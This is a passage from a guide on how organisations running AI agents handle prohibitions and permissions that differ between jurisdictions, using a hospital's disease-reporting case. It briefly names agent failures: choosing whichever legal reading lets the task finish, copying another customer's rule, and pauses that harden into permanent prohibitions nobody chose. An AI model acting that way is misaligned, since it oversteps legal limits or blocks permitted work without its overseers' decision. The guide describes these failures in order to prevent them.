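The last problem can affect far more people than the original law. Suppose 5% of a product's users live in the country that forbids the content, and users everywhere trigger the filter equally often. If the company applies the filter worldwide, 95% of its blocks will affect people the law doesn't bind. The Australian judge raised a similar concern, that other governments might use worldwide removal powers for purposes that aren't benign.

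The strictest rule is therefore a reasonable starting point for a voluntary safety policy, but a company should first check that nobody has a duty to do what the policy forbids. It should also describe the policy as its own choice, so that users can challenge it and the company can change it without waiting for a foreign legislature.

### Treating a local permission as universal

The opposite mistake is to assume that something lawful in one place is lawful everywhere. Suppose C has checked the federal and Californian rules on employment and privacy, and may lawfully use a voice tool to monitor its staff's stress levels. If D adds the tool to its agent and switches it on for every customer, G could be using a system that EU law forbids in the workplace.

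This mistake is harder to notice because permissions are often not written down. A company that finds no rule against an act may report only that the act is allowed. It would be more accurate to write "We found no Californian rule against this on 1 December 2026", so that readers know which law the company checked and when.

A shared permission needs the same fields as a prohibition, including any conditions that came with it. For instance, a regulator may have approved a system only for adults, or only with a doctor supervising it. Permission under one law doesn't remove duties under another. C may be allowed to disclose a patient's name to a health officer, but that doesn't mean it may put the name in a report to other hospitals.

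### When the law is unknown or conflicting

An organisation can follow these steps when it receives a prohibition or permission whose scope it doesn't understand:

1. Stop the agent from carrying out the doubtful act. If a legal deadline is running or someone is in danger, have a person do what is clearly required by an established route.
2. Ask the sender for the source. If the sender can't name one, treat the rule as an unverified warning and give it an expiry date.
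3. Compare each field with the task at hand. List the laws of every place involved, including any duty to do what the rule forbids.
4. Look for an action that satisfies all of those laws, such as leaving out a name where no law requires it or using a different channel.
5. If doubt remains, ask a competent person before acting.
6. Record the answer, the reasons and the date, and set a time to review it.

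An agent should pause and ask for help when it can't tell which law applies, when two duties seem to conflict, or when a mistake would expose someone's data or cause other irreversible harm. It shouldn't settle the question by copying another customer's rule or choosing whichever interpretation lets it finish the task.

The hospital's compliance or data protection officer may be competent to answer ordinary questions. Questions about foreign law need a lawyer qualified in that country. Sometimes the authority that would receive a report can answer fastest.

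A pause needs a responsible person and a time limit, or it may become a permanent prohibition that nobody chose. If no answer comes in time, that person should choose the option that meets the known duties and is easiest to reverse. That might mean making a short phone call now and sending the full record later.

Suppose a tourist who lives in Germany comes to C with suspected measles. The Californian regulation requires C to report to the health officer for the place where the patient lives, but it is unclear about patients who live abroad. D's agent might find a German reporting site and conclude that it should send the patient's record there.

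The agent should pause instead, and a doctor should immediately call the health officer for C's county. The health officer can advise on the report and arrange any contact with German authorities. C's compliance officer can then write a rule for foreign visitors that cites the health officer's advice and includes a review date.
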